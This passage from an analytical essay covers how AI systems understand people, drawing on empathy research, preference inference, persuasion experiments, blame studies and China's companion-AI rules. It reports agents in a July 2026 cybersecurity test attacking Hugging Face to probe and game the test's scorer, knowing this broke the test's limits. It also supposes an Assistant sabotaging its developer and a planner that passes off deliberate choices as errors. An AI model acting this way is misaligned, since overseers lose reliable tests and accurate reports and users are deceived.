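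A human-like Assistant wouldn't necessarily be safe. Marks and colleagues warn that an Assistant that believed people had mistreated it might resent its developer and sabotage the developer's work. Yudkowsky and Soares regard such predictions as anthropomorphic, but if the Assistant is a character drawn from human writing, that is a specific reason to expect it to take offence as people do. Even developers who never aimed for human-like understanding could then end up with the resentful machines that Sandis and Harper warned about.

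### The motive in the Hugging Face incident

In his first essay, Carlsmith observed that when AIs had misbehaved, they had mostly done so for reasons people could recognise, such as finishing a task, being helpful or surviving. He knew of no especially worrying case in which an AI had gone rogue to pursue a strange long-term goal, though he warned that this could change fast. A much more serious incident followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

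Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* after six days of work at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could get it to pass their work, and were less interested in stealing the answers. The agents were also generally inclined to help their peers.

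Anyone who has sat an exam can understand both motives, so the incident fits Carlsmith's observation. But the evidence comes largely from what the agents wrote while they worked, which may not reflect what produced their behaviour. A motive that is easy to state also may not have been intended by anyone, and Yudkowsky and Soares could say that a desire to pass a test even when passing helps nobody is just the sort of drive they expect training to produce.

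The incident is harder to reconcile with Carlsmith's hope that AIs about as obedient as those of late 2025 would be safe enough to help with research. His argument requires AIs to reject harmful actions in the situations they actually meet. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents joined in even though they realised that their actions were unethical and outside the limits of the test.

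## Whether human-like understanding brings human-like misunderstanding

The motives of the Hugging Face agents were easy to recognise partly because the agents had written so much down. People usually have less evidence about one another's motives, and they often misunderstand one another. Sandis and Harper expect a machine that understood us as people do to misunderstand us as people do too. Whether they are right depends on where people's mistakes come from.

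### How well people read one another

In the early 1990s, the psychologist William Ickes and his colleagues developed a way to measure what he calls empathic accuracy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Empathy*, he defines it as correctly inferring what someone is thinking or feeling, and leaves open how people do it. It therefore measures understanding on the ability-based account.

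In a typical study, researchers film two people talking. Each person then watches the recording alone and reports what they were thinking and feeling at certain points. They also guess what the other person reported at those points. Independent judges then compare the guesses with the reports. *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* points out that this is harder than naming the emotion in a photograph of a face, because the guesser has to follow the content of thoughts as they change.

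People can score low at guessing even their partner's thoughts. In *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, judges gave two points for a guess that matched the partner's report, one for a similar guess and none for a different one. Men earned about 20% of the possible points for guessing their partners' thoughts. A man could get that score by matching one thought in five and missing the rest, or by coming close on two in five.

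*Stereotypes and Empathic Accuracy* describes a 1992 study in which male friends inferred each other's thoughts more accurately than strangers did. Neither similar temperaments nor a more involved conversation explained the difference, so the friends were probably using what they already knew about each other. But according to *The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect*, accuracy falls when an accurate reading would threaten the relationship. A machine with no relationship to protect wouldn't have this reason to misread anyone, although it would also lack the friends' shared history unless somebody supplied it.

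### Imagining and asking

The usual advice for understanding another person is to imagine being in their place. Eyal, Steffel and Epley, in *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), described tests of this advice to 336 people. About two-thirds predicted that those who followed it would be more accurate, and 16% predicted that they would be less accurate.

The team then ran 25 experiments. Participants judged emotions from eyes, faces and postures, tried to tell real smiles from fake ones and truth from lies, or predicted the tastes and opinions of partners and strangers. Some were told to take the other person's perspective, and a control group was not. Overall, the instructions made people slightly less accurate, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = −0.23). But they significantly reduced accuracy in one experiment with fake smiles and significantly increased it in another, so it is safer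 to conclude only that the instructions did not help.

The experiments tested whether a deliberate effort of imagination adds anything to what people already do. The control group also had to work out what other people thought or felt, so the results don't show that theory of mind is useless.

The last experiment compared imagining with asking. In each of 104 couples, together for ten years on average, one partner predicted how strongly the other would agree with 20 opinion statements. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about half or all of the statements.

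| What the predictor did first | Predictions exactly right | Predictions they thought were right | Confidence (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy they liked | 4.90 | 12.60 | 7.30 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 3.95 | 13.48 | 7.05 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered statements | 6.35 | 13.53 | 6.65 |
| Asked about the even-numbered statements | 7.43 | 14.45 | 7.00 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.60 | 14.80 | 7.55 |

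Random guessing on the seven-point scale would get just under three right. Even the predictors who asked about every statement missed more than half, because their partners answered in words, which the predictors had to convert into an exact number. Asking about half of the statements improved predictions only for that half. The researchers had expected this because the questionnaire was designed so that one opinion would reveal little about another.

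The people who asked got about twice as many right as those who imagined, but they were hardly more confident. A machine that copied people in this respect would guess badly and also fail to notice whether it had enough information.

### Inferring wants from choices

An assistant often has only a record of what its user chose. To get from choices to wants, it needs some assumption about how the two are connected. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, give the standard one, which is that people are more likely to choose options they value more. With a number b added for how reliably people choose what they prefer, it becomes:

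P(choosing option j) = exp(b × Uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(b × Uₖ)

Here Uⱼ is the value of option j to the person. If b is zero, she chooses at random, and if b is very large, she almost always takes what she prefers. Bayes' rule then works backwards from the choice:

P(wants given the choice) = P(choice given the wants) × P(wants) / P(choice)

Suppose a driver can take the coast road or the motorway. Her planner starts with a probability of one half that she prefers each road, and it assigns a value of 1 to the road she prefers and 0 to the other. Under the formula, she takes the coast road with probability e^b / (e^b + 1) if she prefers it, and 1 / (e^b + 1) if she prefers the motorway. The first probability is e^b times the second, so each trip along the coast road multiplies the odds that she prefers it by e^b.

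| Trips, all along the coast road | Confidence if b = 3 | Confidence if b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 62% |
| 3 | 99.99% | 82% |

Now suppose the driver is often distracted, so her true b is 0.5, but the planner uses 3. After three trips along the coast road, the planner calculates a chance of about 1 in 8,000 that it has misjudged her. The real chance is about 18%. With the right value of b, the planner would need eighteen such trips in a row to reach the same confidence.

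This matters most if the planner asks questions only when it is unsure. If it stops asking once it is 95% confident, a planner that uses b = 3 will never ask after the first trip. One that uses b = 0.5 could go on asking until the sixth. (Underrating her consistency causes the opposite problem, and she'd have to put up with needless questions.)

If her mistakes are random, the planner's estimate of her preferences will improve over time, since she will take her favourite road more often than the other. But people also repeat the same mistake. The hiring manager in Keswani and colleagues' example kept choosing graduates of elite universities despite saying that she wanted a mix of backgrounds. Under the formula, every such hire is further evidence that the manager wants elite graduates, so more data would increase the machine's confidence in a conclusion that may be false.

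### Telling wants from mistakes

A natural remedy would be for the machine to learn the manager's biases along with her wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that it can't do this from her behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function R, which says how much she values each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all her biases. The machine observes only the behaviour, or policy, π:

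p(R) = π

For any reward function whatever, there is some planner that produces the observed behaviour. The proof is very short, because one can always choose a planner that produces π no matter what the person wants. At least four accounts therefore fit the manager's record equally well:

- She wants a mix of backgrounds, but prestige sways her.
- She wants elite graduates and hires them.
- She wants to avoid elite graduates and always does the opposite of what she wants.
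- She wants nothing in particular and simply behaves this way.

Watching her make more decisions wouldn't help. The proof already assumes that the machine has a complete description of what she would do in every situation, and all four accounts predict the same behavior.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce an account of a person's behaviour, and they argue that preferring the simplest account favours the wrong ones. An account in which the person wants nothing needs little more than a description of her behaviour. An account that specifies both her wants and her bias is probably longer. Reversing both her wants and her planner, which turns wants into actions, leaves her behaviour unchanged, so any sensible account has an opposite of about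 the same length.

The consequences could be serious if a machine acts on its guess about what a person wants. Its regret is what the person loses compared with the best plan. Whatever the machine does, some possible set of wants would make that regret at least half the worst possible.

The part of the argument about simplicity is less secure than the rest. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and in a contrived language the sensible account could be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue only that no reasonable language would make it so, and what counts as reasonable is an old open question. Their result also allows that a machine can tell wants from mistakes if somebody gives it assumptions about what people tend to want and how they tend to go wrong. They call these normative assumptions, and point out that people must share some, because we often agree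 about when somebody is behaving irrationally. For example, nobody who met the hiring manager would conclude that she secretly hated the graduates she hired.

Machines need some of our assumptions about one another, and they can't get them just by watching what we do. This seems to be the best argument for giving them at least part of a human-like understanding of people. But an assumption that nearly everyone shares can still be false, and a machine that adopts it will misunderstand people in the same way everyone else does.

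### What language models expect of people

People often assume that others are more rational than they really are. Liu and colleagues tested whether language models do the same, using 9,831 choices between gambles from an earlier study in which at least 15 people had answered each problem. A typical problem might offer $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. By this standard, a purely rational chooser takes the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability.

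When GPT-4o wrote out a chain of thought before predicting what a person would choose, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule of always taking the higher expected value. People's actual choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule. GPT-4o's predictions did contain some information about people, since they correlated at 0.61 with the actual choices, but it predicted that people would follow the rule far more consistently than they did. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to make the same predictions about monkeys, its predictions were less rational and closer to what the people had done.

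The researchers then reversed the task. They showed GPT-4o 47 choices between groups of items, such as sweets, and asked how strongly each choice suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. For example, taking one sweet instead of two others is stronger evidence of liking it than taking it when nothing else is available. GPT-4o's ranking of the choices had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking in an earlier experiment, and both were close to what Bayes' rule would give for a fairly rational chooser. The correlation fell to 0.87 when the items were electric shocks.

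GPT-4o interpreted choices of sweets almost exactly as people do. This is human-like understanding in the strict sense, but it isn't evidence of accuracy, because nobody checked the rankings against what a real chooser had wanted. Real people did choose between the gambles, but the researchers didn't ask other people to predict those choices, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o overestimates people's rationality more than people do. An earlier study, which Liu and colleagues cite, found that people expect others to be less swayed by risk than they really are, so people at least err in the same direction as GPT-4o.

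Some of the models' errors looked less human. When GPT-4-Turbo predicted choices without writing out its reasoning, the team compared its answers with 18 theories of how people decide. The best fit was a mixture in which the model sometimes weighed probabilities correctly and sometimes ignored them, as if a 1% chance and a 99% chance counted the same. People misjudge probabilities too, but their choices did not show this pattern in the same analysis.

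These models date from 2024, and more recent evidence is about what models choose for themselves. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that models' decisions generally fitted expected utility, which is like expected value but counts how much the chooser values each outcome. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that reasoning models maximise expected gains when they have no other instructions, although researchers could make their choices more human-like by inducing something like an emotion.

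Neither result shows how well current models predict people, but there is some reason to worry. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make the choices itself, its answers were nearly as rational as its predictions about others (a correlation of 0.90 with the rule). If newer models also predict people by something like consulting their own choices, they could get worse at predicting people who choose badly as they get better at choosing.

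### Stories about minds, and a test about a copy

Most tests of theory of mind in language models use short stories. In the Strange Stories test, a character says something that isn't literally true, and the reader has to explain why. The character may be telling a white lie or trying a double bluff. Mukherjee and Chang (2024), in *Silico-centric Theory of Mind*, found that GPT-4-Turbo's answers were nearly perfect, although other copies of the same model marked them.

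Researchers had already disagreed about what such scores mean. Mukherjee and Chang cite a 2023 study in which small changes to the wording of standard tests made models fail. Van der Meulen and colleagues (2025) accept that models do well on many of the tests but question whether the ability extends beyond tasks set in language. They also stress that theory of mind varies with culture and with how a person's brain works. A model could do well on stories that most readers interpret alike and still misjudge someone who would interpret them differently.

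In their main experiment, Mukherjee and Chang asked GPT-4-Turbo about another AI. They told one copy of the model that somebody was about to take the Strange Stories test, showed it the test, and asked it to write instructions only if the test-taker would benefit from them. They gave a second copy the same task but added that the test-taker was identical to itself. The right answer, at least for the second copy, was that no instructions were necessary, because the test-taker already knew everything that copy knew and would do very well without help.

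Both copies wrote instructions in all 250 trials. The advice averaged 2,918 characters when the model wasn't told who the test-taker was, and 3,049 when it was told it was advising its own copy. It included looking for hidden motives and remembering that characters may have false beliefs. A third copy, acting as referee, agreed that the instructions would help.

Mukherjee and Chang conclude that the model showed no theory of mind towards other AIs. That may be too strong. Developers train models to be helpful, so a model asked whether someone needs advice may give it almost automatically, even when it isn't needed. Still, the result shows that a model can do very well on stories about people and fail to predict something very like itself. Perhaps it failed because it had learned about test-takers from human writing, where they usually benefit from instructions.

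### Projection and missing concepts

The mistakes so far have at least two sources. One is projection, or an error of likeness, in which an observer overestimates their similarity to another person. A man who always wants the quickest route may assume that his sister does too. The other is an error of difference, in which the observer lacks a concept or an experience that the other person has. The Google Maps planner, for example, had no concept of grief, so it could not explain why a driver avoids the street where her brother had his accident.

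Projection can make predictions more accurate. Eyal and colleagues cite a 1987 study of married couples who would have predicted each other's preferences better if they had given their own. In several of Eyal and colleagues' own experiments, telling participants to rely on their own perspective made them project more but did not make them significantly less accurate. In one task, imagining another person's perspective reduced projection. Participants knew where a girl's sister had moved the girl's violin while the girl was out of the room, and those who took the girl's perspective were less inclined to expect her to look there. But projecting less did not generally make people more accurate, because what they substituted for their own opinions was no better.

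Using our own reactions to predict someone else's works only as far as the two of us are alike. In another experiment that Eyal and colleagues describe, participants guessed how someone had felt about a series of pictures. They were much more accurate when they looked at the pictures than when they watched the person's face, presumably because most people react to the same pictures in similar ways. A machine that relied on its own reactions would have this advantage only if those reactions resembled ours. When GPT-4o predicted people's choices about gambles, its own choices were a poor guide to theirs. Its predictions may have failed because it assumed, as people often do, that others shared its preferences, which weren't very human.

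In the experiment with the copy, by contrast, the model would have reached the right answer by assuming that the test-taker was like itself. A model should therefore not abandon that assumption altogether, but it helps to know whom it resembles and in what respects.

Human-like understanding should mainly reduce errors of difference. A system that has learned our concepts of grief, tact and embarrassment can at least consider them when explaining what somebody did. It would also have the assumptions that, according to Armstrong and Mindermann, observation alone cannot supply. But it may also make the usual errors of likeness, including seeing a plan behind every choice. It might also fail to notice the value of asking, though nothing in the experiments shows that this failure has to come with human concepts.

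Understanding AI in its own terms would instead reduce the mistakes people make about machines. Someone who assumes that a model thinks as she does may expect it to weigh probabilities whenever it mentions them, and would miss the cases in which GPT-4-Turbo seemed to ignore them. Understanding AI this way would improve the machine's understanding of people only indirectly, by showing designers what to correct. The correction is easy in the route planner, because b is a number in a formula and an engineer can lower it from 3 to 0.5. Nobody has written down such a number in a language model, so Liu and colleagues had to infer the model's assumptions from thousands of its answers.

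So the two goals depend on each other more here than Sandis and Harper suggest. The more a machine relies on assumptions about people absorbed from human writing, the more its designers need a way to identify those assumptions.

### When the machine can ask

An assistant could avoid much of this by asking. *Through a looking glass darkly* suggests that the most widely effective way to understand other minds more accurately is to get the other person's view directly instead of inferring it. In the formula for the driver, if her answer to a plain question is reliable enough to count as b = 3, it provides as much evidence as six identical trips at b = 0.5.

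Asking also deals with part of the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. The hiring manager can say that she wants a mix of backgrounds and is unhappy with her record, which none of her hires could reveal. In principle her words are also behaviour, so the machine would still have to assume that people mostly mean what they say about their wants. But that assumption is much easier to accept than a complete theory of her biases. Riedl's robot would have needed to assume even less, because it could have asked whether its owner meant it to pay.

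Eyal and colleagues list several limits to asking people what they think. People may not tell the truth, may not know their own minds, and are often poor at explaining how they reached a decision. The person the assistant needs to understand may also be unavailable. An assistant writing to a landlord about a leak can ask the tenant what she wants, but it can't ask the landlord how he will take the letter. Even a willing user would soon tire of an assistant that asked about everything.

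A system that asks users questions must also infer what they might care about, if only to decide which questions are worth asking. Human concepts help with this. For example, a route planner can ask a driver whether she is avoiding a street for a personal reason only if it can consider that she might have one. It doesn't have to guess the reason, and it probably shouldn't try.

### A comparison that would settle it

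No study has yet compared these ways of understanding a person directly. Ickes's method offers a good starting point, because it checks every guess against a report that the guesser hasn't seen. Researchers could film people in conversation, collect their reports, and then give the same recordings and background information to several predictors. These could include:

1. the person's friends, and some strangers;
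2. a language model with instructions to imagine being the person;
3. a statistical model that predicts from past behaviour without attributing beliefs or feelings.

Each would make its predictions once without asking anything and once after asking a few questions it chose. What people say about themselves can be wrong, so the researchers should also compare the predictions with what the person later chose and whether she was still happy with the choice. In a second part, people and current models could predict the same choices in the gambles, to fill the gap that Liu and colleagues left.

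*The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect* separates how closely a judgement follows the truth from whether it is consistently too high or too low. A predictor that always overestimated someone's distress by the same amount would follow every rise and fall but be wrong every time. Instead of relying only on an overall score, the researchers would need to measure both, along with how confident each predictor was when it made a mistake.

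The most informative measure would be whether the predictors fail on the same cases. If the language model misreads people where their friends do, and does so more often than an equally accurate statistical model, then human-like understanding does bring human-like misunderstanding. If the language model is accurate where friends fail, a machine could have our concepts without making our mistakes. A third possibility is that a few good questions make every predictor almost equally accurate. Then whether the machine thinks about people as people do would matter much less when the person is there to answer, and the case for human-like understanding would have to rest on people who aren't, like the landlord.

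## Whether being understood by a machine changes how people feel and act towards it

A tenant whose AI assistant helps her write to the landlord about a leak may feel grateful to it for finding the right words, or angry with it if the letter makes things worse. Sandis and Harper hold that neither feeling would be justified, because an assistant has no good or ill will towards its owner, and they want assistants to stay that way. Evidence that people often get angry with machines wouldn't refute them, since people can have unjustified feelings. Whether such feelings do any harm is a separate question.

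### Blame and the feelings that go with it

People blame machines. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies of blame when people and autonomous machines act together. In the first two, participants blamed an agent more if it had broken a norm, and the increase was as large for machines as for people. In the third, the more participants blamed either the person or the machine, the less they blamed the other.

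An experiment reported in Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* compared a driver who used an AI assistant with one who used a navigation instrument without AI. Participants called the AI assistant a mere tool but still held it partly responsible for both successes and failures, which they didn't do with the ordinary instrument.

Meier and colleagues conclude that people hold machines they see as autonomous to the same moral standards as humans, but this may be too general. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants preferred to blame the human rather than the AI, even when both had made the same decision. They also saw the developer as an important cause of the outcome, and then attributed less of it to the user.

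People can blame a machine without resenting it. An insurer, for example, can decide that a machine was at fault without feeling injured by it. *Blame games* comes closer to testing for reactive attitudes such as resentment because it measured emotions. Its 250 participants responded to a minor or serious error by a person or an AI, and the person's errors aroused stronger negative emotions at both levels of severity. So people may apply much the same norms to machines as to one another and still feel less strongly when a machine breaks them. Even that weaker feeling may be frustration rather than resentment, since people can also be frustrated by an object such as a fallen tree.

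These studies provide less evidence about gratitude. Giving a driving assistant part of the credit for a safe arrival is the counterpart of blaming it for a crash, but a driver could give it that credit without feeling thankful.

### When people forgive a machine

Strawson pointed out that "he didn't mean to" can remove resentment of a particular act. *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) describes an experiment that tested this kind of excuse with human and robotic partners. After the team ran into a hazard, the partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had put the mission first and chosen the fastest route despite the risk. The first explanation restored participants' belief in the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while the second restored only their belief in its ability. The researchers found no difference between human and robotic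 partners.

Benevolence is close to what Strawson means by good will. The participants apparently judged whether the robot cared about their safety, and thought less of it when it had knowingly put them at risk. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people exempt machines from such reactions, whether or not they should.

A robot can also regain some trust after a deliberate choice by justifying the choice, which means naming the norms and values it upheld. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments, with 3,596 participants, on robots that had to break one norm to follow another. Justifications reduced disapproval and restored trust more than explanations of why the robot had acted. Participants who disagreed with what the robot had done still blamed it, but a justification improved their view of its general ability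 to make trustworthy decisions.

The two results may be compatible. A machine that says "I put the mission first" tells its partner that her safety came second, whereas one that justifies its choice can appeal to a value she shares. But neither experiment shows that people *should* trust the machine again. If developers rewarded a route planner for keeping its users' trust, it might learn to describe deliberate choices as errors. A planner that sent a driver down a flooded road to save time could say that it hadn't detected the flood, and she would forgive it for an error it hadn't made.

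### Whether the feelings are justified

*Beyond bullshit* argues that chatbots produce apologies because they echo what people say, and that they probably aren't the kind of linguistic or moral agents that can apologise. If that is right, it is a mistake to forgive a chatbot because it said sorry. It would usually be a mistake to resent the chatbot in the first place too, since it makes little sense to resent an agent that cannot take responsibility for an offence.

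This supports Sandis and Harper's view of present chatbots, but their claim that such attitudes could never be justified depends on what future machines are like. The developer can also still be blamed. Suppose a company rewards a companion program for keeping users in conversation, and the program learns to make a lonely man feel guilty about logging off. Even if the program bears him no ill will, the company has been indifferent to his interests, and he has good reason to resent the company. So participants who traced the harm back to the developer weren't necessarily confused about machines.

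The possibility that a machine has something like emotions is harder to dismiss than it was in 2017, because researchers can now look for them with the same methods that revealed the feature behind GPT-4o's malicious behaviour. A pattern of activations would do part of what resentment does in a person if it appeared when the model processed stories about people who had been wronged, grew stronger when a user insulted the Assistant, and made the model less helpful when researchers amplified it.

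Finding that a model represents resentment wouldn't show that the model felt anything. A model needs some representation of resentment to continue a story about a resentful colleague or to recognise that a user is angry, and the same pattern might serve both purposes. Chalmers' point about propositions applies here too, because the finding leaves open whose resentment the model represents. Amplifying the pattern would show only how it affects the output.

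If an insult made an assistant do a user's work badly, she would be harmed even if the assistant had no feelings. Whether her anger at it was justified would depend on more than that harm, including whether the assistant could understand a complaint and answer for what it had done.

### Companionship and flattery

According to SiliconANGLE (2025), a study found that 45.8% of Chinese university students had used AI chatbots in the previous 30 days, and that these students had significantly higher levels of depression than those who hadn't. The chatbots may have made them more depressed, but depressed students may also be more likely to use chatbots, and loneliness or a bad term could lead to both. The figure also covers any chatbot use, including by students who only wanted help with an essay.

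Randomly assigning people to use a chatbot or go without one would deal with the first problem, but it wouldn't show whether any effect came from being understood, because a chatbot also gives people something to do, answers at any hour and rarely disagrees.

Flattery is easy to confuse with understanding. A woman who has quarrelled with her sister may feel understood when a chatbot tells her that she was right, although it has heard only one side. A friend who understood them both might tell her to apologise, and she might then feel less understood. So a user's report of feeling understood can't show how well the system understands her, and a company that trained its chatbot to get more of these reports could end up rewarding flattery.

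### Persuasion without a relationship

Someone who understands us well may also change our minds more easily. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people to test how persuasive current AI systems are. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

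The AI systems moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. The systems also beat debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, even though the debaters helped choose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Later, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. This coaching improved their results by only 1.0 point, which could have been chance.

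The researchers then limited an AI to messages about as long as the debaters' and made it reply about as slowly. The table compares each persuader with an unrestricted AI in the same experiment.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before reply | Points behind unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
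| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Less than 1 | – |

The limits removed all of the AI's advantage over the coached debaters. They presumably left its ability to understand people mostly unchanged, so that ability can't explain the advantage by itself. Hackenburg and colleagues think the quantity of information explains it. The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and the limited one made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far the groups moved opinions. The average number of accurate claims accounted for 75%, and participants were largely unable to tell which claims were accurate.

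Participants' ratings also help separate feeling understood from a human-like manner. They rated the limited AI about 12 points lower than the unrestricted one for both the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned. They felt 6.8 points less understood by it but found it 7.5 points more human-like. In this comparison, the AI that seemed more human was less persuasive. Feeling understood may have contributed to persuasion, since both were lower with the limited AI, but people may also feel better understood by anyone who gives them a full answer.

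No experiment varied how well the AI understood its listeners while keeping everything else the same, and the instructions told the AI to persuade by giving information. The results therefore show that an AI can beat experts at persuasion without relying on special insight into its listener, but not that such insight would add nothing. Making many claims may even substitute for knowing which argument to use first, as a friend might. One explanation the team considers is that a persuader who makes more claims is more likely to hit on one that appeals to a particular listener.

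Some evidence suggests that an attentive style adds little to persuasion. Human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. But the persuaders had chosen their own approach, and someone who tries to listen may still not understand the other person.

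In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, while talking to a canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. Participants found the AI more empathetic than the canvassers. They also rated it higher on every way of encouraging donations that the researchers asked about, though the researchers suspect that these ratings partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

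Most of the effect on opinions was gone five to ten months later. It had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 for AI and from 7.3 to 0.4 for people, which was too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, the researchers detected no effect on a new decision to donate. But the participants had talked to strangers, and a companion that talks to someone every night has many more chances to influence them. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would make the effects last or grow.

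### China's limits on emotional relationships

China has tried to regulate influence that works through a relationship. In April 2026, its internet regulator and four other agencies issued rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July. According to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, an official at the regulator acknowledged the benefits of AI in education and elderly care but pointed to growing concerns about mental well-being.

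Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the rules cover services that imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication in order to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants, educational tools and similar services that don't provide it. The law firm City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the full text, gives the main duties of companies that offer such services:

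- They must not flatter users so much that they cause emotional dependence and damage users' real relationships, or manipulate users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests.
- They must not make it a goal to replace social contact, control users' minds or make users dependent.
- They must not offer virtual partners or relatives to anyone under 18, and need a parent's consent to offer other human-like services to children under 14.
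- They must make clear that the user is talking to an AI, remind him of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and let him leave without trying to prolong the conversation.

The rules don't ban companions for adults, and they encourage companionship for the elderly, the one exception Sandis and Harper allowed. They also require companies to notice when a user is in extreme distress and respond with calming messages and encouragement to seek help. If the user's life appears to be in danger, the company must intervene and contact their guardian or emergency contact. A service can't do this without judging how the user feels, so the rules require some understanding even as they restrict the relationship.

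A company that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, about $1,500 to $15,000. If the violation endangers life or health and causes harm, the fine can reach 200,000 yuan. These are small sums for a large company, but the authorities can also order it to stop the service.

In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, a Chinese article on regulating these services more precisely, Dong and Wang (2026) criticise the rules for unclear definitions and for using too simple a standard to decide who is vulnerable. They propose considering users' mental condition. That would help protect a depressed man of 40, whom the rules for children and the elderly don't cover, but a company would need to learn more about his state of mind.

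The definitions also matter for ordinary assistants. A program that helps someone plan a weekend for her bereaved father is a work assistant, or close to one, until she starts telling it about her own grief every evening. A chatbot that changed people's opinions by listing facts, as the AI in the persuasion experiments did, would probably fall outside these rules, because it wouldn't need a continuing emotional relationship to persuade them.

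### Telling understanding from manner

A machine's human-like manner can change how people react to it, even when it understands nobody. IMPO's *When Expressive Humanoid Robots Are Awkward, People Become Wary, Study Says* reports that expressive robots that made mistakes in conversation aroused more suspicion and lost more trust than emotionless ones. People saw the mistakes as breaches of social norms rather than technical faults. Their levels of oxytocin, a hormone often associated with affection, rose along with their suspicion. An expressive face may therefore be enough to start some of the quarrels Sandis and Harper expected from machines that understand us.

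An experiment could separately vary how well an AI understands people and how warmly it writes to them. Participants would describe a problem, such as a dispute with a landlord. Half would get advice based on what they had written, and the others would get advice based on another person's account of a similar problem. The second kind of advice would sound just as attentive but miss what mattered to them. Within each half, some would get the advice in warm, personal language and the rest would get the same points as plain notes. The researchers would keep the length, speed and number of factual claims the same, since those may explain most of AI's advantage in persuasion.

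The system would then make the same mistake with everyone, such as getting the date of a meeting wrong. Researchers could measure how angry participants were, whom they blamed and whether they would use the system again. They should also ask participants how well understood they felt, and have independent judges compare the advice with what each participant had written, because flattery could make people feel better understood without making the advice fit them any better. To study dependence, researchers would need to continue the experiment for several weeks and record how much time participants spent with other people.

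If participants resented the warm system's mistake more, whether or not it had understood them, designers could avoid many of these quarrels by giving an accurate assistant a plain manner. That wouldn't help if participants were angriest with the system that had understood them, perhaps because they took its mistake for unwillingness.

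## Whether models use concepts that people lack

Designers can make an assistant's manner warm or plain, but its manner doesn't show which distinctions the model used to choose its words. Some of those distinctions may be machine-native concepts, which people lack, but only experiments can show whether a trained model has any. The clearest positive result comes from a program that doesn't use words.

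### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, and became stronger than any person. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked inside AlphaZero for concepts that chess players didn't have.

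They define a concept as a unit of knowledge. It must help with some task, another player or program must be able to learn it, and it must contain nothing superfluous. They also assume that the network represents a concept as a direction in its activations, so that an activation lying further along that direction contains more of the concept. To find one, they proceeded as follows:

1. They chose positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. Whatever the stronger version knew about these positions, it had probably learned late in training.
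2. For each position they took the line of play that the search favoured and several inferior lines that it had considered.
3. They looked for the simplest direction that scored higher along the favoured line than along the inferior ones.

In symbols, for a single pair of lines:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every move t

Here zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations after t moves of the favoured line and the inferior line, and v is the direction. The norm ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v, and keeping it small sets most of those numbers to zero. An all-zero v would satisfy the inequality as written, so the search needs some minimum gap to rule that out. If AlphaZero chose the line to prevent something, the inequality is reversed.

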